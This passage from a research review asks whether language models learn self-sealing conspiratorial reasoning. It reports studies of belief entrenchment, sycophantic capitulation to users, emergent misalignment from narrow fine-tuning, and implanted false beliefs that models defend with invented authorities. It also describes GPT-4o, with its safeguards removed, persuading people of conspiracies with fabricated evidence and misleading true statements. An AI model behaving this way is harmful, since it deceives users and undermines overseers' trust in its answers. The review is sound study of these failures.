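| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B without written reasoning | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B with written reasoning | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.09 | 0.25 |

GPT-5.1 correctly withdrew a defeated conclusion only 3.5% of the time when the rules had exceptions. Written reasoning almost eliminated the gap for Qwen3-32B, but GPT-5 mini, which also reasons before answering, had one of the largest gaps. A habit of saying "yes" would also produce a gap, because "yes" is right after a supporting fact and wrong after a defeating one. That habit can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.1's gap was much smaller for categories.

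In the tests with exceptions, the models also had to say whether each fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or made no difference. GPT-5 mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening but gave the right answer about the conclusion only 20.3% of the time. This pattern depended partly on the order of the questions. When the researchers asked about the fact's effect first, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy at recognising weakening facts fell from 97% to 26%, and Qwen3-32B's bias gap rose to 0.82 when it answered without written reasoning.

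Models can also keep a wrong answer when nobody presents contrary evidence. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, had models answer questions immediately, then answer them again with full written reasoning. When Qwen3-8B's immediate answer was wrong, it gave the same wrong answer after reasoning 26% of the time on a broad knowledge test and 62% of the time on a set of short mysteries and similar puzzles. A much larger Qwen model repeated 32% and 59% of its mistakes on the same tests.

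Some repetition would happen by chance, especially on questions with few possible answers. The rest could happen without the model defending its first answer, because whatever misled it the first time could mislead it again. Similarly, when the researchers asked each question 20 times and most of the answers were wrong, the model tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

Qwen3-8B sometimes reached one answer partway through its reasoning and a different one at the end. When the researchers showed it both answers without saying which was which, it picked the later one more than 95% of the time. On the puzzles, it never picked the earlier answer when that answer was correct. Asking three different models to solve disputed questions, without showing them either answer, improved average accuracy by two to three percentage points.

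### Giving way to objections

Users can often talk a model out of a correct answer. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after being asked "Are you sure?" In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed only 4% to 11% of their answers after the same question, but 15% to 34% when the user asserted something false. OpenAI's o3, which performed best among that study's reasoning models before any pressure, wrongly gave way in 18% of trials.

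Models seem to be getting firmer. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) compared 60 of them and found that newer ones hold their position more often. Percentages from separate studies are harder to compare because researchers have used different models, objections and answer formats, as *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) documents.

Models are much more likely to give in to pressure when they can't check the answer themselves. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) analysed 103,939 replies to 13 kinds of pressure. On hard questions, most concessions came from models that couldn't reliably solve the problem, and models that could solve it rarely abandoned the right answer. Two models adopted the user's wrong answer to difficult puzzles in 19.2% and 12.5% of cases with reasoning switched off, but never did so with maximum reasoning. When users described a personal choice, which has no answer to check,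 the models endorsed it in 77% of conversations.

A model that can't solve a problem has some reason to defer to a user who might. "Are you sure?" gives it much less reason, because the question contains no argument or alternative answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges like this made models abandon correct answers but didn't lead them to correct wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026), however, reported that an empty challenge can help a model correct itself if the model has enough room to reason before replying. Both results suggest that a model forced to reply briefly may respond to the doubt itself instead of rechecking its answer.

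### How the same model can cling and yield

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, separated the two tendencies in one experiment. Google's Gemma 3 12B first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers then told it what another language model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was, and Gemma made a final choice. They had invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They showed Gemma its own first answer in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

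Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 39.2% of the time with the answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 0.21, although the answer gave it no new information about the city.

When the researchers then told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size, Gemma no longer favored it. It changed its answer 33.2% of the time when an answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. In an easy task where the researchers displayed a wrong answer as Gemma's own, Gemma changed that answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying its own earlier words.

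Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose it is 0.8 sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its credence should become:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma on average lowered its credence about 2.6 times as much as it should have. In this example, its credence would fall to 0.37 and it would switch answers. When the answer was visible, the drop was about twice as large as it should have been, but seeing the answer added back about 0.21. Gemma would keep its answer with a credence of about 0.67, which is almost right, but only because the two errors nearly cancel out.

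Gemma gave about the right weight to advice that agreed with it, so it didn't show confirmation bias, the human tendency to favour evidence for existing beliefs. GPT-4o and a larger Gemma model showed the same two tendencies. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to visible answers, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence.

This may help to explain the conflicting results of the other studies. A model that reasons alone reads its own earlier words and meets no disagreement, so it can become more confident without any new evidence. Once someone objects, it may give the objection too much weight. DeReLab fits this explanation less well, because some of the models it tested, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini, usually kept a defeated conclusion when the rules had exceptions. But the models were given the defeating facts without being told they were wrong, and models may react more strongly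 to disagreement than to a fact whose consequences they have to work out themselves.

### The difference between entrenchment and sealing

The Martingale Score measures belief entrenchment as a statistical slope, but self-sealing reasoning also requires a story that explains the contrary evidence away. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the claim that a carmaker hid a fault, then reads an independent audit that found none. An entrenched model might mention the audit, return to its earlier arguments and end at 0.83. A self-sealing model might conclude that the carmaker bribed the auditors and also end at 0.83, and the Martingale Score would not distinguish the two.

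The score can also fail to detect sealing. Napolitano's completely insulated believer keeps the same credence whatever the evidence, so every change is 0 and the slope is 0, the same as for a perfectly coherent reasoner. If a model sealed only one theory and reasoned well about everything else, that theory would hardly affect a slope calculated from hundreds of questions.

Refusing to change an answer also doesn't prove that a model's reasoning is self-sealing. GPT-5 mini accepted that the new facts weakened its conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway. This is a mistake, but a self-sealing reasoner would have denied that the facts counted against the conclusion. Tests that use objections are ambiguous in the same way. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* criticises studies that record only whether a model changed its answer, because they group together very different responses. Such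 studies would count a model as holding firm whether it rechecked its calculation or accused the user of working for the plotters.

None of these experiments checked whether the models made up such stories, and several gave them little opportunity to do so. A model that can answer only "a" or "b" can't claim there was a cover-up, and in Wason's game the player has no reason to suspect that the experimenter is lying.

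## Can training teach the style, and would it spread?

Training gives a model many ways of arguing, then makes some more likely. A model could therefore have learned self-sealing reasoning from conspiracy texts even if it rarely reasons that way when answering questions. Fine-tuning experiments show that training on a narrow set of examples can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, and that models will defend false beliefs they learned from thousands of documents. But no one appears to have trained a model on one conspiracy theory and then measured whether it believed unrelated ones or explained away contrary evidence.

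### Learning how believers argue

To predict its pretraining text well, a model must pick up what kind of author wrote each passage, such as a believer, a debunker or a novelist whose invented plot turns out to be real. Take the unfinished sentence "The inquiry cleared everyone, which". A reporter might continue with "ends a two-year investigation", and a believer with "proves how far the plot goes". Suppose a believer would write the second ending 30% of the time and any other author 0.1% of the time. Its probability is then:

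P(ending) = P(believer) × 0.3 + P(other author) × 0.001

If 5% of the people who write such sentences are believers, the ending has a probability of about 1.6%. If the same author has already dismissed photographs of the Moon landing sites as fakes, and this raises the probability that the author is a believer to 90%, the probability of the ending rises to about 27%. The photographs have nothing to do with the inquiry, so a model that makes this prediction has linked the two subjects through the author's treatment of evidence. The conspiracy texts in the LOCO corpus often mix subjects, so training on them would give a model many chances to learn such links.

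Models may not represent authors this neatly, and they could predict some of the text from which words often occur together. Learning to predict what believers write doesn't make a model a believer, since it also learns to predict what their critics write.

Early models did repeat the theories themselves. In *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation*, Levy, Saxon and Wang (2021) gave GPT-2 neutral openings such as "The Earth is" on 17 subjects and collected 20 continuations of each. GPT-2 affirmed more conspiracy theories at lower temperatures, which make a model choose its most likely words more often, although the number fell slightly at the lowest setting. The increase was clearest for UFOs, 9/11, the Holocaust, the flat Earth, the Illuminati and the Moon landings.

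Levy and colleagues distinguished word-for-word copying from new text that expresses the same ideas, but they couldn't tell the two apart without GPT-2's training data. Neither would show that GPT-2 had learned the reasoning, because a sentence can say the Earth is flat without defending that claim. The result is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-2 came before developers routinely trained models to act as assistants.

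In the inquiry example, fine-tuning would change how likely each kind of author is before a conversation begins. Training on polite, accurate answers makes a helpful persona more likely and an angry forum poster less likely, whatever the subject. If models work this way, a few hundred examples about one subject could affect their answers about many others.

### Narrow lessons and broad changes

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, and the models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the broader change disappeared when Betley's group presented the same code as material for a security course. With that framing, the examples no longer suggested an author who wanted to harm the user.

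*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the effect to a small set of patterns in a model's internal activity that exist before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking these patterns throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no harmful training produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects also increased misalignment. If the same is true of conspiracy writing, which covers many subjects, a little text about each of many plots could teach a general outlook better than a lot of text about one, but nobody seems to have tested this.

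The patterns may come from characters in the models' pretraining data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight models before and after harmful fine-tuning, using sparse autoencoders, the method that Mai and colleagues had applied to coincidences. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and being an assistant. Adjusting a single feature made ordinary models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and a similar adjustment returned misaligned models almost to normal.

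Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text associated with the features that had these effects, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This search identifies text that resembles a feature, which is weaker evidence than removing the text and retraining the model. The personas might also differ from the one that conspiracy texts would teach. People who write about conspiracies usually see themselves as victims or heroes, and a model that imitated them could reason badly without becoming malicious.

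*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that persona explanations treat models too much like people, and proposes to explain the spread by how similar the training data and the test questions look to the original model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the spread is broad but uneven. They could partly predict which questions would get bad answers by looking at the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning. If similarity explains most of the effect, the style might spread from training on a theory about phone masts to answers about vaccines, because conspiracy texts on the two subjects resemble each other. The same training might have no effect on how the model judges a failed test in a computer program.

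### False answers without harmful content

Most claims about the Moon are harmless, unlike the code in Betley's experiment, which could hurt someone. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (*Knowingly Wrong*, 2026) therefore fine-tuned models on false but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. One mild error put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while an extreme one had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

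The more wrong the training answers were, the more misaligned the model became on unrelated questions. After training on wrong mathematics answers, Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned answers 4% of the time at the mildest level of error and over 60% of the time at the most extreme. The fine-tuned model answered open questions wrongly but still assigned more probability to the right answer in a multiple-choice test. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the misalignment is caused by the conflict between what a model asserts and what it still represents as true.

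To test this, the researchers used two methods to teach models 12 false versions of recent events. In the first, the training examples came from a model instructed to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. In the second, they came from a model given a coherent description of a world where the outcome was true. The second method produced deeper belief and, for 11 of the 12 facts, less misalignment. Among models trained with the first method, those that still represented the truth more strongly were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 excluding one unusual fact.

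Conspiracy theories usually come as coherent stories from people who believe them, so training on one might give a model a sincere false belief without making it generally dishonest. But a sincere believer can still reason in a self-sealing way. The experiment measured only misalignment, so it doesn't show whether the coherent stories made models more suspicious of official accounts.

### Implanted beliefs under challenge

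In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly models hold beliefs learned from coherent stories. They implanted 24 false facts, each in a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they described a world in which it was true and had a language model write 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. They then fine-tuned the copy on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. One copy learned that the usual temperature for baking a cake is 450°F, not 350°F. Another learned that Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, which they actually rejected.

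Most of the beliefs survived direct challenge. The Kansas model was told that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. It still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, and attributed this to "verified information". In a four-turn debate, another model pointed out contradictions, and the fine-tuned models often argued for the false fact with details from the invented world. Models that had only read the false fact in a prompt gave it up much more easily. Beliefs that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity, were also weaker.

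Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, then asked it to reason for longer, look for contradictions and question its own knowledge. Its belief in the facts barely fell, and it changed its position while reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. In one answer, it wrote that recipes commonly recommend 350°F but still gave 450°F. This resembles the belief entrenchment that He and colleagues measured, although Slocum and colleagues had chosen the beliefs themselves.

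Some of the replies also resembled self-sealing reasoning. When the researchers presented outside facts that conflicted with an implanted belief, models often claimed that both could be true with a "nuanced understanding". This works as a vague auxiliary hypothesis because it protects the belief without explaining how the facts fit together. But a model that replies this way isn't treating the facts as support for the belief or accusing anyone of planting them.

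The same models' belief in the implanted facts fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. A self-sealing reasoner could have dismissed that account as propaganda. But the drop doesn't necessarily show good judgement, because search results supporting a false fact had a similar effect on the original Llama, which had started with the correct belief. The models seem to accept search results whether they are true or false. By Napolitano's standard, the implanted beliefs were not insulated, since ordinary evidence could change them.

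Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, describe a response closer to self-sealing reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each with its fact in a tag at the beginning, to make the model believe any new fact later placed in the tag. After training on 10,000 facts, the model answered 86% of simple questions as if the new facts were true, without naming the prompt as its source, up from 9% before training. In some replies, it invented authorities that supported the false fact and dismissed the true account as outdated.

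Almost any book or article that disagrees can be dismissed by assuming it is outdated. Still, the model gave up its belief more easily than models trained on a single fact when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. The documents described a world where the fact was true, so the model may also have been filling in the background of that world instead of defending itself against evidence.

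Warnings in the training text did little to stop models from adopting false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document that identified it as synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened only the most implausible beliefs. But models didn't adopt a belief when they trained on conversations that included an instruction to pretend it was true. The researchers think the model then attributed the false claims to a role and left its ordinary persona unchanged. So labeling a conspiracy theory as false may not stop a model from learning it, although a real debunking article also argues against the theory.

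These models may be poor substitutes for one trained on a conspiracy theory among billions of other documents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on one false fact biases a model's internal activity towards that subject. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduced the bias but also affected how strongly the model believed the fact. Some of the persistence in these experiments might therefore come from concentrated training.

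### Teaching an outlook without stating it

Self-sealing reasoning is a habit, so a model might learn it from examples that never mention a conspiracy. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether brief reactions can teach a general belief in this way. They drew on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, influences what a person notices, how they react to events and how they explain them.

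The researchers wrote reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the viewpoint of six core beliefs. Three were negative (worthless, unlovable, incapable) and three were their positive opposites. They trained separate versions of ten open-weight models on about 343 reactions for each belief. Words that named a belief appeared in no more than 1.2% of the replies. The models then answered a questionnaire that offered six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief.

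Before training, the models chose a given belief 16.7% of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. After training, they chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often on types of questions the training hadn't covered. These included questions about why an event had happened, where the increase was 10 to 24 points. These questions are the part of the study closest to conspiracy theories, since a person could similarly learn to react to a late bus as if the driver had meant to leave them behind, and later explain a power cut as sabotage.

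Wu and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Training on neutral reactions didn't produce the same shift, and overlap between the training examples and the questionnaire explained little of it. The models also favoured the particular belief they had learned over others that were equally negative or positive. The effect also appeared in tasks that looked nothing like the training. On factual questions that both kinds of model could answer, those with the "incapable" belief chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those with the "capable" belief.

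The way the researchers presented the reactions affected the size of the shift, as it had for the implanted facts. Llama 3.1 8B shifted by 22.0 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were another person's thoughts and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. The worksheet examples still produced about half the effect of the model's own replies. Articles that quote conspiratorial arguments to criticise them might similarly pass on some of the reasoning, but the worksheets did not criticise the thoughts the way a debunking article would.

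An important weakness of the result is that much of the shift didn't depend on the situation in the question. When the researchers subtracted the score each reply got after the neutral prompt "Say something", the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. The models may have learned a general preference for certain kinds of sentence more than a new way of interpreting events, although that doesn't easily explain the results on the factual questions.

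The effect was separate from emergent misalignment. The trained models gave misaligned answers to at most 0.1% of the questions from Betley's work, compared with 9% to 17% for models that others had trained on harmful advice. So a general outlook can spread without making a model malicious. But the six beliefs were about the self, and the study doesn't properly test how the models handled evidence against them. The questionnaire included questions about this, but the researchers left them out of the main analysis because 60 of the 343 training examples used similar ones.

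### From one theory to others

Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) ran the closest existing experiment in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on many conspiracy theories and found that it also became less truthful about some that weren't in the training data. The model might have learned a conspiratorial outlook, or simply to endorse any conspiracy theory it was asked about. Because the training covered many theories, the result doesn't show whether one would be enough, and the researchers didn't present the model with any evidence against the theories.

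Corso and colleagues don't answer the question either, because they prompted models to predict a believer's answers. Fine-tuning on a single theory would avoid this problem, as long as the later questions didn't mention a believer.

Even then, some spread would be reasonable. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* gives the example of a model that learns of a new planet and becomes more confident that publishers will update astronomy textbooks. Similarly, a model that comes to believe NASA faked the Moon landings has reason to trust NASA less about aliens. It has much less reason to doubt a vaccine trial by a foreign university. If it came to doubt the trial more anyway, that would be better evidence of a monological belief system, especially if the model cited the Moon plot in support.

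One result suggests that a single false belief can have wide effects. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. Models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling the difference, although the model trained on thousands of tagged facts kept most of this ability. The documents about a single fact probably contained many invented names and details, which may have taught the models to accept unfamiliar things as real. Accepting too much also differs from conspiratorial thinking, which combines belief in the plot with distrust of everyone who denies it.

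### Could later training leave the style behind?

Developers train models to reject well-known false claims. Some people suspect that this removes the claims but not the general style, so a model would deny that NASA faked the Moon landings but still protect a new theory from evidence. The gap that Corso and colleagues found between UFOs and hidden truth is consistent with this suspicion, but also with reasonable scepticism.

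Later work by Jan Dubiński, Betley and others, summarised by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, provides better support. Models fine-tuned on harmful examples and then on harmless ones looked well behaved in general tests, but they were still misaligned when a prompt resembled the harmful training. Mixing ordinary data into the harmful data had the same result. A conspiratorial style could survive in a similar way, appearing when a user writes like a member of a conspiracy forum but not in answers to neutral questions.

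There is also a good argument against the hypothesis, which is that if narrow lessons in bad behaviour spread, narrow lessons in careful reasoning should be able to spread too. Developers are well placed to benefit because they train the persona users normally meet. In an experiment reported in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers taught models new behaviours under personas such as "Competitor". In all nine conditions, the new behaviour spread more widely outside the persona if they had first trained that persona to respond more like the model's default one. By the same reasoning, training the default persona to weigh evidence about vaccines could improve how it treats evidence about a mayor's death.

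The Gemma 3 model without safeguards scored higher, which suggests that removing them also affects more than a list of known claims, though agreement bias may explain part of the difference.

Later training is therefore unlikely to leave the style untouched, but it may well make the style less common without erasing it. Researchers could learn more by giving a model the same contrary evidence before and after its developers fine-tune it. If both versions explained the evidence away equally often, but only the earlier one repeated familiar conspiracy theories, the hypothesis would be right. The test would need both neutral prompts and prompts that resemble conspiracy forum posts, because Dubiński's results suggest that neutral questions alone could make the later version look better than it is.

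## Do models reproduce the style when they write or argue on request?

Models can still produce the style on request, whatever effect later training has on it. They have rewritten conspiracy articles as polished news prose and persuaded people to believe in conspiracies. Complying with such requests reveals little about how a model reasons on its own, but some experimental results tell us more, such as those from a test in which researchers told a model to argue for a conspiracy using only accurate claims.

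### Recognising the traits

Bates and colleagues built a collection of conspiratorial writing, marked with the CONSPIR traits, to test how models handle it. They took 41 articles on older subjects, such as the death of Princess Diana, from the LOCO corpus, and 18 on newer subjects, such as COVID-19 vaccines, from GlobalResearch, a website known for spreading conspiracy theories. Over 18 weeks, two annotators marked the passages that showed a trait, labeled each with its most prominent trait, and explained their choices. The collection has 1,974 excerpts of about 80 to 120 words each.

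The annotators often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce, their agreement was 0.57 overall. It was 0.55 for overriding suspicion, 0.39 for immunity to evidence and −0.04 for contradictory beliefs, which were rare. The overall figure is a joint calculation, not an average, so it can be higher than the figure for every trait. One of the researchers then settled the disagreements. When a colleague relabelled 31 excerpts without seeing those decisions, agreement between the two was 0.52 on a similar scale.

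Immunity to evidence is the trait closest to self-sealing reasoning, but the annotators' guidelines defined it more broadly. The label covered writers who treated contrary evidence as the plotters' work, but also those who merely dismissed evidence, attacked its source, or denied well-known facts without mentioning any evidence. Someone who wrote only that vaccines never work could receive the label without trying to explain any contrary evidence.

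Bates and colleagues then tested whether models could find the traits. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of real cases that it finds. Suppose 100 excerpts show immunity to evidence, and a model applies that label 80 times and is right 40 times. Half of its labels are correct, and it has found 40% of the cases, so:

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 0.44

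The table shows the best scores from the main tests, averaged over the traits and multiplied by 100.

| | Finding every trait | Finding the most prominent trait |
|---|---|---|
| People | 62 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38 | 57 |
| Always answering "overriding suspicion" | 14 | 17 |

The gap between people and models is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers scored the annotators against final labels derived from the annotators' own, which favours the people. Llama also lost points by sometimes answering that an excerpt had no traits, when every excerpt had at least one. Once the prompt required it to name a trait, its best score for the most prominent trait rose to 67. All three models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

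### Rewriting conspiracy texts

For the rewriting test, Bates and colleagues chose 50 claims that fact-checkers had refuted. For each claim, they found the five most similar conspiracy excerpts and picked the most sensational one. They asked six models to rewrite all 100 texts "to sound more journalistic" and sorted the replies by whether the model complied, refused and redirected the conversation, or engaged with the text while noting that it was false or doubtful.

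On average, the models complied with 40.3% of the conspiracy excerpts and 19.7% of the fact-checked claims. The difference appeared in each of the four models for which both compliance rates are known:

| Model | Complied with conspiracy excerpts | Complied with fact-checked claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 30% |
| Gemini | 42% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 8% |

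DeepSeek R1's refusals differed most between the two kinds of material. It refused 48% of the fact-checked claims but only 2% of the conspiracy excerpts. Recognising the style didn't seem to make a model refuse to reproduce it. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o identified the traits about equally well, but Claude refused 44% of the conspiracy excerpts and GPT-4o refused 6%.

The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite the entire collection, and it refused 10.3% of the time. Only nefarious intent and immunity to evidence were significantly associated with refusal. Immunity to evidence is the trait most like self-sealing reasoning, and GPT-4o refused more often when a text showed it. Bates and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's safeguards react to obvious signs, such as a villain or an open dismissal of evidence, and miss the subtler traits. Another possibility is that writers who dismiss evidence have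 to contradict it, so their texts contain more statements that GPT-4o recognised as false.

The contrast between the two kinds of text may have little to do with conspiratorial reasoning. The fact-checked claims were single sentences, while the excerpts ran to about 100 words. One claim was that vaccines caused 50 million deaths during the 1918 flu pandemic, and removing the falsehood leaves nothing to rewrite. A longer excerpt may contain opinions, complaints and facts that a model can rephrase without supporting the theory. One excerpt, for example, mocks the climate "crisis" but gives roughly correct figures for the rise in carbon dioxide. The fact-checked claims may also have been more familiar, since the models' training data probably included published rebuttals of them.

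Bates and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They argue that length can't be the whole explanation, because Claude refused the two kinds of text at nearly the same rate (44% and 48%), while DeepSeek's rates differed. But some models may be more sensitive to length than others, and even Claude complied much more often with the excerpts. A test with false claims and conspiracy excerpts of equal length would show whether length explains the difference.

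Even that test would measure only a model's willingness to help. In one example that the researchers counted as compliance, the model rewrote a text claiming that people at the highest levels of government accept the murder of children. It changed this to "growing allegations" and attributed the rest to unnamed critics. The rewrite is harmful because it makes a baseless accusation seem legitimately debatable, but the model didn't assert the accusation as its own view.

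To learn about the model's reasoning, researchers would have to look at what it added to the excerpts. If an excerpt said only that city officials had killed a mayor, and the rewrite added that an inquiry had cleared them because it was part of the plot, the self-sealing argument would have come from the model. Bates and colleagues didn't label the rewrites for the traits, so we can't tell from their results how often this happened.

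### Persuading people

A model has more opportunity to supply its own reasoning when it argues with a person, because the person can answer back. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in which 2,724 Americans talked with GPT-4o. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave ratings between 25 and 75, which excluded firm believers and firm sceptics. Each person then sent up to ten messages to GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against the theory.

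The experiments used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, the standard version, and the standard version told to use only accurate arguments. The table shows how many points belief changed on average.

| Version of GPT-4o | After arguing for the theory | After arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.8 | −11.2 |

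GPT-4o was about as good at increasing belief in conspiracy theories as at reducing it, unless the researchers told it to be accurate. Its standard safeguards made no significant difference. One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o without the safeguards cited supposedly classified documents and laboratory tests that had found barium and aluminium in the air. By the end, the participant was 99% confident and wanted everyone to stand up to those in power. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be harder to misuse in this way.

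In the experiment without safeguards, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when GPT-4o argued against their theory, compared with 8% when it argued for it. But people rated the conspiratorial version's arguments as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more when they talked to it. These conversations also made them somewhat more likely to believe other conspiracy theories. People who already scored high on a general conspiracy questionnaire were harder to talk out of their theory.

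The new beliefs didn't last once people heard the other side. After the final questions, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the AI might have misled them, and a second chat corrected its false claims in detail. In the experiment without safeguards, belief fell by 17.7 points, to below its original level. By Napolitano's standard, these beliefs weren't insulated. However, people got the correction within minutes, along with a warning that their source was unreliable. Someone who has believed a theory for years, on the word of people they trust, may be much harder to correct.

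### What the instruction to be accurate changed

Costello and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of each factual claim from 0 to 100. When standard GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory, its claims averaged 77. Instructing it to be accurate raised the average to 90, almost the same as when it argued against a theory (91).

GPT-4o also failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of these conversations. The researchers read 60 of those failures and found that GPT-4o often began by supporting the theory, then argued against it as it brought in accurate facts. On average, the conversations in which GPT-4o failed lowered belief in the theory by 14.4 points, although it had been instructed to raise belief.

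This suggests that GPT-4o was role-playing. A sincere believer told to use only accurate arguments would keep making the same ones, because they already think those arguments are accurate. GPT-4o dropped many of its false claims, so it must have been able to distinguish them, at least roughly, from true ones. It also sometimes switched to arguing the other side, rather than explaining away inconvenient facts as a self-sealing reasoner would.

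When it did keep to its task, GPT-4o could still mislead people with true statements, a tactic known as paltering. For example, a model might mention that the CIA really gave people LSD in the 1950s and let the reader infer that the agency was also behind a recent death. Across the three experiments, even the most accurate quarter of conversations in favour of a theory raised belief in it by 8 to 13 points. Checking each claim separately would not catch this, because the model misleads by leaving things out.

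### How models and people met objections

A persuasive argument for a conspiracy theory need not be self-sealing. A model can win someone over with invented laboratory results without having to explain away contrary evidence. In the conversation about aircraft, the participant's replies went from concern to alarm to a call for action, which gave GPT-4o few objections to answer. Other participants may not have objected much either, since they had all chosen theories they found partly believable.

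The main analyses don't show what GPT-4o did when people objected. They cover changes in belief, the accuracy of claims and whether GPT-4o tried to persuade. The researchers judged this last point from its first reply, before anyone could object. They also told GPT-4o to stay on its assigned side and, in two of the experiments, allowed it to invent evidence. If it had answered a sceptic by claiming that officials were hiding the proof, it would have been following instructions. We would learn more from the same answer in the experiment that required accuracy, because there GPT-4o wasn't allowed to make up a cover-up.

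When a model argues against conspiracy theories, the self-sealing replies tend to come from the people it is arguing with. In a 2024 experiment, a chatbot called DebunkBot reduced people's belief in a theory of their choice by 20% on average, and most of the effect remained two months later, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) studied the transcripts to learn why some participants resisted. Several dismissed the chatbot as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another thought it accepted anything in writing as the truth. People can use objections like these to dismiss any evidence the chatbot offers, because the objections discredit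 the chatbot without addressing the evidence.

In Popular Science's *How an AI ‘debunkbot’ can change a conspiracy theorist’s mind*, a reporter pretending to doubt the Moon landings raised a similar objection, asking the chatbot how it could trust figures from corrupt government sources. The chatbot acknowledged the concern and pointed to more data. Whether that was a good answer depends on where the data came from. More figures from the same government would add little, but measurements from another country would be stronger evidence, like the foreign court's inquiry into the mayor's death.

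### Arguing openly when little is known

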